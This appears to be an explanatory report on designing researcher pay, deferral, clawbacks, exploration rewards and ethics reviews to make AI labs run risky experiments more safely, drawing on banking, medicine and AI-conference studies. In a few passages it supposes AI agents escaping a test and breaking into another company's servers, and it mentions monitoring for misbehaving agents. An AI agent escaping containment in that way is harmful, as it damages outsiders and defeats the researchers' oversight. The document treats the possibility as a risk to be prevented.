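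Strong incentives led officers to read more of each file than weak incentives did. Officers approved 11 percentage points fewer of the loans that went on to default, and almost as many of the good ones. When Cole and colleagues adjust for differences between individual officers and files, the 11-point estimate falls to 6 points and could be due to chance. The bank's profit per approved loan rose by about $150 to $175. Pay for volume raised approvals by about 8 points.

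Cole and colleagues also concluded that paying officers for volume made them see loans as safer than they were, but the evidence is weak because the effect on the officers' overall ratings almost vanished after the same adjustment. Such a bias would be worrying in researchers who have to rate the danger of their own experiments.

To test the effect of delayed pay, the economists paid some officers 90 days after the session instead of immediately. They looked at sessions in which officers had to spend 3 rupees to open each extra section of a file, so that reviewing it carefully had an obvious cost. The table compares each scheme with weak incentives paid immediately.

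| Scheme | Sections read per file | Share of loans approved | Profit per approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives, paid immediately | +0.25 | −6.0 points | +$40 |
| Strong incentives, paid after 90 days | +0.01 | −1.7 points | −$60 |
| Pay for volume, paid immediately | −0.13 | +9.3 points | −$166 |
| Pay for volume, paid after 90 days | −0.15 | +9.0 points | −$55 |

Delaying pay eliminated the extra reading that strong incentives had produced, which is the clearest result in the table. The differences in profit between immediate and delayed pay could easily be due to chance. There is slight evidence that delay made pay for volume less harmful, which would make sense if delay weakens bad incentives as well as good ones.

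Ordinary impatience can't explain such a large effect, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying a payment by 90 days reduces its value by only about 2%. The officers may have been short of cash or doubted that the money would come. A session also paid only about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage of $2.50, and few people will keep track of a few dollars for three months. AI researchers already accept stock that vests over years, so they would probably respond less drastically to a delay in a much larger payment.

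The experiment shows the drawback of deferring pay but not the benefit, since the economists already knew the outcomes of the loans and learned nothing by waiting. A real bank would learn a lot, because more than 90% of defaults on these loans came within five months.

Another version resembled a clawback. Officers under strong incentives received 200 rupees at the start and could lose it through bad decisions, whereas normally their earnings for a session couldn't fall below zero. These officers read slightly more than those under strong incentives alone, but the difference could be due to chance, and the loans they approved were no more profitable. Losing 200 rupees, or $4.50, is a much milder threat than losing a year's bonus.

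Differences between the officers mattered more than any of these schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort read about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while Cole and colleagues estimate that strong incentives raised reading by 23%. An AI company might therefore gain more from hiring conscientious people for dangerous experiments than from redesigning their pay.

### Bank rules and what banks did about them

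In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, published principles meant to stop bonuses from encouraging excessive risk, and national rules followed. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that by 2021 British bankers had to wait three to seven years for their bonuses, and banks could claw them back for seven to ten years if performance was severely poor. The rules applied to "material risk-takers" as well as top executives, which at Barclays meant 1,746 people. The UK shortened some of the deferral periods in 2025.

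Hoffmann and colleagues argue that keeping bankers' pay at risk for longer won't necessarily make them more careful, because shareholders write the contracts. In their model, bankers already do what shareholders want, and shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank if things go badly. A deferral rule doesn't change what shareholders want, only what they must pay to get each kind of behaviour, and they can adjust whatever the rule doesn't cover.

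A rule that makes banks defer bonuses for a long time can backfire. For example, a bank might earn $10.0 million from cautious lending and $9.5 million from bold lending, before bonuses. If motivating staff to be cautious costs $3.0 million and motivating them to be bold costs $2.8 million, the bank makes $300,000 more from cautious lending. The rule might then raise those costs to $3.6 million and $3.0 million, perhaps because caution takes larger bonuses and long delays make large bonuses especially expensive. The bank would now make $100,000 more from bold lending, so it would switch.

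Hoffmann and colleagues found that rules deferring bankers' pay reliably reduce risk only if the required delay is moderate and the bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere. Very long delays always backfire. The researchers would rather make shareholders put up more of their own money, so that the bank has its own reason to be careful, and use deferral as a supplement.

Banks can also respond by raising fixed pay. A banker who discounts at 10% would value a $1 million bonus due in five years at about $620,000 today. To keep the banker, the bank might add salary, which it can't take back later. If it replaced half the bonus with salary, the banker would have less to lose than before the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and others as evidence that banks adjusted pay in ways like these.

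The rules could change salaries without making banks safer. Their effect on safety is hard to measure because they came into force across whole industries while regulators were also making banks hold more capital. A bank that later took fewer risks may have been responding to the pay rules or the capital requirements.

Top AI researchers have lucrative offers elsewhere, so on this theory a moderate deferral rule could work for them. But the model concerns employees who could each cause the bank to fail, and few AI researchers are in that position. The larger problem is that an AI company's owners, like the bank's, may gain from risks that would mostly harm others, and a law that delayed researchers' pay would not make those owners want safer experiments.

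### Does unvested stock already work as deferred pay?

Unvested stock makes researchers wait for pay, but harm reduces the stock's value only by lowering the share price. The researcher in the earlier example, with a $6 million grant, lost $145 from a $20 million accident. That researcher would lose the $1 million that would make the precaution worthwhile only if the company's value fell by a sixth.

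Dismissal is a more realistic threat. A researcher dismissed after one year would lose $4.5 million, well above the $1.6 million in the five-year case. But that loss falls to $3 million after two years, $1.5 million after three and nothing after four, so dismissal over harm that appears in the fifth year would take away none of the original grant. With faster vesting, the loss reaches zero sooner. A researcher who leaves for a rival also escapes dismissal, and the rival may replace the stock left behind.

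A company could partly address the problem of late harm by holding back some vested shares for several more years, including after the researcher leaves. It would have to define in advance what cancels the shares. If the trigger is a serious incident, the amount held back must be enormous, and careful researchers will sometimes lose their shares through bad luck.

Researchers could instead forfeit delayed pay for skipping a required precaution. Suppose auditors catch one in five researchers who skip the $10,000 precaution. A forfeit of $50,000 would then be enough to remove the expected gain from skipping it, however rare the incident it guards against. Delaying pay would still be useful, since auditors may need a year or two to go through old logs. This works only for precautions the company thought to require, but the forfeit is small enough to come out of an ordinary bonus.

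Any forfeiture rule also gives people a reason to hide evidence. A researcher whose shares vest in March would rather nobody looked into an odd result until April. The company could reduce this temptation by letting people who promptly report their own mistakes keep their shares.

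## How do incentives change what researchers choose to explore?

A researcher who loses pay when something goes wrong has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to avoid anything new. The second reason hardly mattered for Virgin Atlantic's captains, because the airline already knew how to save fuel and just wanted them to do it more often. Researchers seldom know whether an idea will work until somebody tries it, and the answer may take years. Their failures are also useful if other people hear about them and learn what not to try. But *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) points out that companies treat failed research as a trade secret, so researchers elsewhere waste effort on the same dead ends.

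### Paying people to try things that may fail

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a two-period model to work out how an employer should pay an employee who can repeat a method known to work, explore one that may not, or do nothing.

In an invented example along these lines, a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never works. A researcher who sticks to the familiar method for two years gets one success on average. One who starts with the new method gets 0.4 successes in the first year. In the second year they keep the new method if it worked and go back to the familiar one if it didn't, which gives

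0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

successes, or 1.1 over both years. The new method is worth trying first even though it will probably fail, because the researcher learns something they can use later.

Now suppose the company pays $100,000 per success, and the researcher has $1.5 million of stock that vests in the second year. The table gives the expected total.

| How the company pays | Familiar method | New method first |
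|---|---|---|
| For successes in both years, with a secure job | $1,600,000 | $1,610,000 |
| For successes in the second year only, with a secure job | $1,550,000 | $1,570,000 |
| For successes in both years, with dismissal after a failure in the first | $825,000 | $680,000 |

Exploring would be worth $10,000 more to the researcher than not exploring, but the threat of dismissal makes it worth $145,000 less, mostly because of the stock. New methods also often take more effort. If the extra effort for this one were equivalent to losing $15,000, the researcher would find it worth trying only under the second scheme. The researcher still has a reason to work in the first year under that scheme, because what they learn then raises their pay the next year.

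Manso finds that, in general, an employer who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer also has to commit to this in advance and give prompt feedback, so that people drop bad ideas sooner. Job security isn't always best, because the threat of dismissal discourages doing nothing as well as exploring, and either effect can be larger.

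### A lemonade stand with a better location

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that made decent profits in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was by a school, but a stand there needed quite different lemonade.

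The main groups differed only in how they were paid.

| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits ended the game | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 for anyone whose game ended early | 65% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more, but less systematically. 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for the last 10 rounds.

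Ederer and Manso designed the game so that the best location was somewhere new. If the previous manager had already found it, exploring would have wasted participants' time. The effect of pay may also depend on details of the task. *On Repeat* (2026) used another lemonade-stand task and a Scrabble task, and found no significant effect of the incentive scheme in either, although working iteratively improved people's results. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the original experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, and was still listed as ongoing in March 2026.

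People may also respond weakly to rewards they are unlikely to get. In the treasure-hunting game from *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, raising the reward for a first discovery did not make players explore more, apparently because first discoveries were rare. A large prize for a breakthrough in AI safety could have little effect for the same reason.

### Biologists with time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that if he hadn't produced strong data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

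In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) examined whether more scientists would pursue risky research if failure had milder consequences. They studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit that supports people rather than projects. It usually appoints them for five years, while a typical NIH grant lasts three, and it keeps paying for two more years if it drops them. Its first review is lenient. About 16% of the scientists lost their appointment at the first review, compared with 28% of those who reached the second, and the quality of their recent work clearly affected the decision only at the second.

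The institute chooses outstanding people, so comparing them with average biologists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but depended on grants from other funders, especially the NIH. They estimated each person's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from their earlier publications, funding, career stage and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's choices. Then they compared how much each group's output changed.

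The Howard Hughes scientists' output of papers rose by 39% relative to the others, their output of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and in the most-cited 1% by 97%. They also worked on newer topics and moved further from their earlier ones. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, so an employer who judged the programme at that point would probably have cancelled it. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years.

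They also had 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as a sign that the scientists took more risks, since a jury that simply picked the best people should have picked people with fewer flops. But these scientists also published about 39% more papers, so the proportion of flops may hardly have changed. It is hard to be sure because the two figures come from different statistical methods. The greater change in topics seems to be better evidence of exploration.

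The institute did not appoint scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something original. It also gave its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore supports Manso's theory but does not separate the effect of patience from the effects of talent and money.

An AI company could fund a few researchers for five years to do safety research that has no early results to show, and promise not to judge them on the first three years. Some of them might achieve little, and *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) notes that models of innovation treat shirking as a possible drawback of long-term rewards. Because AI changes so fast, five years is also a long time for someone to work on the wrong problem.

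### Why drug companies rewarded two kinds of research together

Researchers explore more when their company is patient, but patience doesn't determine what they explore. An AI company wants both capability and safety research, and rewarding one can draw effort away from the other. Drug companies had a similar problem. They needed applied research to find compounds they could patent, and basic research to understand how diseases and drugs work, which might help many projects years later.

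Managers could count patents, but until the late 1970s they had no good way to judge basic research, so they mostly paid fixed salaries. In 1978, Squibb announced captopril, a blood-pressure drug its researchers had found by testing compounds on a particular biological mechanism in glassware, instead of giving them to animals to see what happened. As this approach spread, the basic research that companies needed became more like university science, and companies could judge it by their researchers' publications and reputation among other scientists. Some companies began promoting people on this basis, while others resisted doing so into the 1990s.

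In *Balancing Incentives* (1999, revised in 2004 as *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research*), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern studied nine companies that did about a quarter of the world's private drug research, using internal records from 1975 to 1990. They used more than 100 interviews to score each company on how much a researcher's promotion depended on their standing among scientists outside the company. They measured the reward for applied research by how much a team's budget rose after it produced more patents than expected.

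Rewards for outside standing and rewards for patents went together. Where outside standing counted for little, the budgets of teams with more patents than expected grew by about $180,000 more than those of teams with fewer than expected. Where it counted for a lot, the difference was over $350,000. An average team's whole budget was about $1.6 million. The economists also found this link when they looked at changes over time within the same research programmes.

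Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory explains why a company would do this. In the earlier example, a researcher divided effort between capability and safety work, and a total reward of 1.0 for each led to 0.67 units of each. If the company raised only the reward for capability work, to 1.2, safety work would fall to 0.53. To keep safety work at 0.67, the company would have to raise its reward to 1.1.

Strengthening the rewards for both safety and capability research works only if the company can measure both. If safety research became more important but stayed just as hard to measure, the same theory would imply weakening the reward for capability research. The drug companies could strengthen both rewards because outside scientists were, in effect, evaluating their basic research for free. AI companies that don't let their safety researchers publish lose much of this outside evaluation.

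Some drug companies tried giving basic research to a separate group. According to Cockburn and colleagues, such groups tended to become "ivory towers" that published many papers and contributed little to new drugs. Most companies therefore relied on small teams that did both basic and applied research. A separate AI safety group could have the same trouble if it studied problems that the people training the models never asked about. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out this drawback of splitting the job.

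The evidence is limited because the data include only five changes in promotion policy, and some managers may like strong incentives of every kind. A drug company also had a selfish reason to keep the balance, because basic research eventually gave it drugs to sell. But much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to outsiders, so an AI company that understood this theory perfectly might still reward capability research more.

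### Will researchers take less money for more freedom?

Some researchers value choosing and publishing their own work enough to give up pay for it. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by asking biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers. When he compared offers to the same person, employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower salaries. Comparing offers to different people would have hidden this, probably because the best biologists were offered both more freedom and more money.

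Later work only partly supports Stern. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed American doctoral students in science and engineering and found that their willingness to give up salary for the chance to publish varied widely. The students were considering hypothetical jobs, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, but the samples also covered different fields, so both results could be right.

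Letting safety researchers publish might therefore be a cheap way for an AI company to attract some of them, and it would let outsiders judge their work. But researchers who want freedom don't necessarily care about safety. French-Owen described OpenAI's researchers as following whatever problems interested them, and more freedom would let them do so more often, whether or not those problems mattered to anyone outside the company.

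### When failure hurts somebody else

Manso's model includes only an employer and an employee, and a failure costs the employer some income. At an AI company, an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, which wastes computing power, or because AI agents escaped and broke into another company's servers.

In the two-year example, starting with the new method brought 0.1 extra successes. If each success is worth $1 million to the company, that is a gain of $100,000. Suppose each failure of the new method has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is 0.6 × 0.01 × $20 million, or $120,000, so society would be better off if nobody tried the method. A company that followed Manso's advice would still encourage the researcher to try it.

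Paying researchers for long-term results doesn't necessarily deter harmful experiments. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) models an engineer who tests new product features and earns a bonus for each launch plus a share of its long-run value. A test can make a harmful feature look good by chance. In the model, the engineer can bear less than his share of the losses from harmful launches, and may then profit from an experiment that does more harm than good. These losses fall on the company, and harm to outsiders would add to the problem.

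A company can tolerate failed research while being strict about how researchers conduct it. A researcher who spends a year on a training method that turns out to be useless should keep their job and stock. Someone who tests the same method without the required network checks should face consequences, even if the method works well and nothing gets out.

### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Aviation and medicine have a name for this approach, "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. Punishing every error teaches people to hide errors, while excusing everything removes a reason to be careful. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote an influential guide for hospitals that separates three kinds of behaviour. An AI company might apply it as follows:

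- A researcher mistypes a network setting. This is human error, so the company supports the researcher and changes the software to catch such mistakes.
- A researcher stops reading the logs closely because nothing has ever gone wrong. Marx calls this at-risk behaviour, and the company should explain the danger and remove whatever made the shortcut attractive.
- A researcher knows that agents can reach the internet and runs the test anyway to meet a deadline. This is reckless, and the company punishes it.

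NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules within 10 days. The waiver excludes deliberate breaches, crimes and accidents. An AI company could similarly promise not to penalize researchers who report near misses.

The categories are harder to apply after somebody has been hurt. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 other anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was described as temporary or permanent. When a temporary injury was described as permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. A researcher whose test leaked might likewise look reckless for a choice that would have seemed normal before the leak. To guard against this, a company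 could ask reviewers to judge what the researcher did without telling them how much damage followed.

Reason also recommended a substitution test, which is to ask whether a similar person with the same training would have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing the individual makes little sense. But if everyone at a company skims the logs, nobody can be blamed under this test for skimming them. The company would then have to change the habit, and punishing the one person whose test went wrong probably wouldn't do that.

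Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it falls. BP's workers at Texas City had to trust their managers to draw it. At an AI company, the manager who judges whether a researcher was reckless might also have set the researcher's deadline.

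## What has been tried with AI developers themselves?

Some of these schemes have been tried with AI developers, mostly outside the frontier companies. The harms at stake were usually discrimination or loss of privacy, not escaped agents, but these developers have more in common with frontier AI researchers than pilots or doctors do.

### Rewards, reminders and better data

The strongest of these studies, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), is a randomised experiment that varied both what developers could earn and what they knew. About 400 programmers each built a system to predict people's maths scores from the kind of details found on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers already had. If an employer used a system like this and it underrated women, most of the harm would fall on applicants the programmer had never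 met.

About four in five of the programmers were taking a machine learning course at a large university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. Half of these students had less than eight months' work experience, though 31% had already worked as software engineers for well-known companies. The rest were 60 freelancers hired online. Each programmer got one of four packages, chosen at random:

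- data from an unrepresentative sample, of the kind that makes predictions biased
- data from a representative sample
- the unrepresentative data, with a reminder that AI systems can be biased
- the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for such samples

The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group. According to the trial's registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua 2019, *Biased Programmers?*), students had to reach one of two accuracy levels to pass and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

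Most of the bias came from the unrepresentative data. Programmers with better data produced less biased systems, and about a third of that benefit came from their working longer and responding more to the rewards. In an invented example, a programmer with poor data fixes one error an hour and works for 10 hours. With better data, the programmer can fix two errors an hour, or 20 in the same time. But because the work is now more worthwhile, the programmer works for 12.5 hours and fixes 25. Of the 15 extra errors fixed, 5 are due to the additional hours.

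Money and information therefore worked best together. If an AI company paid researchers for spotting misbehaving agents but its monitoring software didn't cover the tests, the payments would probably have little effect.

The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little about bias. This is possible because the average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts (leaving aside luck that nobody could predict):

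bias² + variance

Bias is how far off the predictions are on average, and variance is how widely they scatter. Suppose a system underrates women by 6 points on average and its predictions have a variance of 64, so its squared error is 6² + 64 = 100. A more careful programmer might cut the variance to 36, which would reduce the error to 72. A bonus for accuracy would reward this improvement, even though the system would still underrate women by 6 points.

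Programmers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their systems were worse than those of programmers who got only the reminder. Better programmers were presumably more likely to understand the paper, so the advice may explain only part of their results. This is a reason for AI companies to build precautions into the software researchers already use instead of sending them instructions.

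Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased systems. But men's errors tended to coincide more with other men's than with women's, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. If people with similar backgrounds also overlook similar dangers, an AI company should want research plans checked by people whose backgrounds differ from the researchers'.

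The experiment is better evidence about the effect of knowledge than about the effect of money. The researchers rewarded accuracy rather than reductions in bias, although this favoured less biased systems because they tested the systems on a representative sample. The four-page summary also describes most of the effects in words rather than figures, so it doesn't show whether a larger reward did more good than a reminder that cost almost nothing. A homework grade is also a much weaker incentive than a frontier researcher's stock. The registered plan was for 200 professional developers as well as 264 students, so students ended up with more weight in the results than intended.

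### Grants that wait for a review

Stanford University has gone further and made research money depend on an answer about harm. Universities already have boards that protect the people who take part in experiments, but federal rules tell those boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. In 2020 a group of Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover some of what the boards leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it worked in its first year, with grants from the university's institute for AI research:

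1. Applicants write a page or more on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what they will do about them.
2. The institute picks the projects it wants to fund on their scientific merits and sends only those to the review panel.
3. At least two academics, one from the project's broad field and one from a different one, comment on each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
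4. The panel passes some projects and asks the others to respond. They go back and forth until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding.
5. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the second half of the first step, which requires specific plans for reducing the risk.

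The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every one. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. The applicants had a grant at stake and had just spent time thinking about risks, so they probably hadn't thought of many of the ones they left out.

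Some of the resulting commitments were specific. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel warned that the tutors might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on different groups of students and consult experts on fairness in education.

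Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After some discussion, its members promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although an employer could easily build a device without those protections.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a margin of error from 37% to 77%. Researchers on 12 of the 35 small projects did not reply. If the review influenced none of those projects, the share would be about 38%.

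In the interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed, including one who considered making privacy the leading question of the research. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely started. Five thought it had changed nothing, and the last said it might have changed something if the data had not already been collected.

The study had no control group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and researchers who depend on the university's money may hold back criticism of its procedures. The people who ran the scheme also evaluated it, though they brought in outsiders for the interviews. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The study is decent evidence that such a review is practical and that researchers tolerate it, but weak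 evidence on how much it reduces harm.

One survey answer does support making the review compulsory. Every researcher was willing to go through it again, but among those whose projects had passed without a response, 37% would do so only if they had to. The requirement may also have worked partly through pride. One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed".

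By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation from the AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) and members of the review. Biased data or systems came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter has no new figures on how often projects changed, but it describes one case that resembles the dangers frontier companies worry about. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had planned. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help, which led the panel to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

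### Statements, checklists and flags

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Authors got little official guidance and were unsure how anyone would assess their statements, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), which analysed 300 of them. Authors discussed effects on privacy, jobs, the environment and other matters, with varying detail and certainty.

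*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024), in a review of this research, described the quality of the authors' reflections as "spotty at best". That is unsurprising, since most authors had presumably finished their research before they began the statement. A researcher who discovered a serious danger at that point could describe it, but could hardly redesign the experiments before the deadline.

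NeurIPS relaxed the requirement the next year by making the question about harm part of a longer checklist on responsible research, which was meant to give authors more guidance and flexibility. The conference still uses a checklist, and reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reproduces a review form that cites the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and lists reasons to flag a paper, such as discrimination, poor privacy, harmful applications and missing safeguards.

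An ethics flag from a reviewer can affect whether a paper is accepted, unlike a statement that nobody assesses. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. But authors can submit a rejected paper to another conference, and *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examined how they respond to the criticism when they resubmit. The researchers used ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions between 2022 and 2026. The researchers found later versions of 446 of these that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared each with the original.

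| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing information that identified people, getting consent, restricting access to data and adding safety tests. Some authors may have made them for other reasons, so the flags could have caused fewer than 76. But the table also leaves out authors who dropped a dangerous project. Reviewers can also make mistakes, and an author who ignores a mistaken complaint has done nothing wrong.

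Nishi and colleagues also read the full correspondence on 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. If each reviewer has a one in four chance of raising it, a new panel of four would miss it with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Authors might therefore reasonably change nothing if fixing the problem would mean months of new experiments.

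To close this gap, Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. They also want conferences to review the ethics of a project before the experiments are done.

### Staff whose job is to raise concerns

Companies that build AI products have also hired people to find harms and persuade colleagues to prevent them. The evidence on how well this works comes from interviews, which can reveal obstacles but not how common they are. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about which features of major companies helped or hindered this work. They treated it as a problem of how a company is organised as well as what individual employees believe.

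*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study, found that ethics workers had little formal authority in companies that prioritised products and product metrics. They had to rely on charm and influence, and often took a high personal risk by pressing their case. The risk seemed especially acute for staff from marginalised backgrounds. Former OpenAI employees have described similar pressures, but the interviews suggest that the problem predates those accounts and extends beyond OpenAI.

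In such a company, an engineer loses nothing by ignoring a warning, but the colleague who gives it may lose goodwill or a promotion. Suppose each warning has a 20% chance of changing a product and damages the colleague's relationships by the equivalent of $5,000. The colleague then loses the equivalent of $25,000, on average, for each warning that succeeds. Someone who cares a lot about the public may accept that loss a few times, but probably not every month.

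Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 industry researchers who published in computer science. Four things affected whether the researchers dealt with the harms of their work: their relationship with product teams, a culture that put innovation and speed first, misunderstandings about what counts as an effect on society, and a lack of support. A bonus would do little about the last two. With the researchers' help, Deng and colleagues designed a form for thinking through a project's effects and tried it with 15 interns, but the form doesn't give the people who use it more time or authority.

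### What a researcher loses by ignoring the risk

Each scheme left a developer who preferred to carry on as before with a different cost to bear.

| Scheme | What ignoring it costs the developer | Evidence of changed work |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about bias | Perhaps some accuracy, and so part of a grade or prize | Randomised trial: better accuracy, little change in bias |
| Impact statement at NeurIPS | Probably nothing, once the page is filled in | Studies examined the statements, not later research |
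| Ethics flag at ICLR | Possibly a rejection, after which the authors can try elsewhere | Methods or procedures changed in 17% of resubmitted papers |
| Review before a Stanford grant | The grant, or a delay in getting it | 4 of 16 researchers named a concrete change |
| Advice from a company's ethics staff | Often nothing | Interviews only |

Stanford's review is the only one with a large sum at stake, averaging about $400,000 per proposal. The money may not explain why 58% of Stanford's researchers reported an influence while 17% of the conference's flagged papers changed, because the first figure is the researchers' own opinion and the second comes from reading the papers. Four of 16 interviewees could name a change, which is a fairer comparison with the 17%, and that gap is small enough to be chance. Early timing could explain any real difference as well as the money could, because Stanford's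 review comes before the work starts and the conference's comes after it is finished.

Funders also have to ask about harms if they want applicants to consider them. The National Science Foundation makes the "broader impacts" of research one of its two criteria for awarding grants, so applicants have a strong reason to address them well. But funders' questions mostly concern benefits to the public, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that this gives applicants little reason to mention harms. The members of Stanford's review have asked the foundation to add a question about harm.

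Even at Stanford, researchers must satisfy the panel to get their money, and the easiest way to do that may be to make a promise. The plan was to check promises once a year in the researcher's report to the funder, but by then the team has its money. Researchers can drop their promises once the person who wanted them has no more leverage, as the conference authors did with their concessions after a rejection.

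Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar review to something its researchers need, such as permission to hire. At an AI company, the obvious choice is computing power, which can be granted in stages. A panel might release a tenth of a project's processors for a small trial, and the rest only after someone has checked that the promised safeguards work. Most of the pressure would then come after researchers have made their promises, when they are most likely to break them. The panel would also avoid the difficulty of measuring safety, because it would only need to verify precautions the researchers had described.

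The panel would have to be able to refuse approval, though, and Stanford's institute kept the final decision for itself. That did little harm at a university, where the funder could wait a few weeks and had no rival about to release the same research. An AI company that kept the final decision would be most tempted to overrule its panel just before a launch.

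## Should the incentive fall on the researcher, the team or the company?

When an AI company overrules its review panel to meet a launch date, an executive usually makes the decision. Rewarding only researchers for safety would not change that executive's reasons for hurrying. But a reward shared by the whole company may have little effect on a researcher who skims the logs, because each person's share is so small.

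### Ten people and one bonus

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the case where an employer can see what a team produces but not what each member contributed. Each member alone bears the burden of their own effort but shares the result with the rest of the team, so they gain by leaving the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose ten researchers share a safety bonus equally. Each one who reads their logs properly loses $1,000 in delayed work and adds $4,000 to the team's expected bonus. Their own share of that $4,000 is $400, so reading the logs leaves them $600 worse off. If all ten read their logs, each would receive $4,000 for $1,000 of delayed work, a gain of $3,000. But any one of them could gain $3,600 by skipping the work while the other nine did it.

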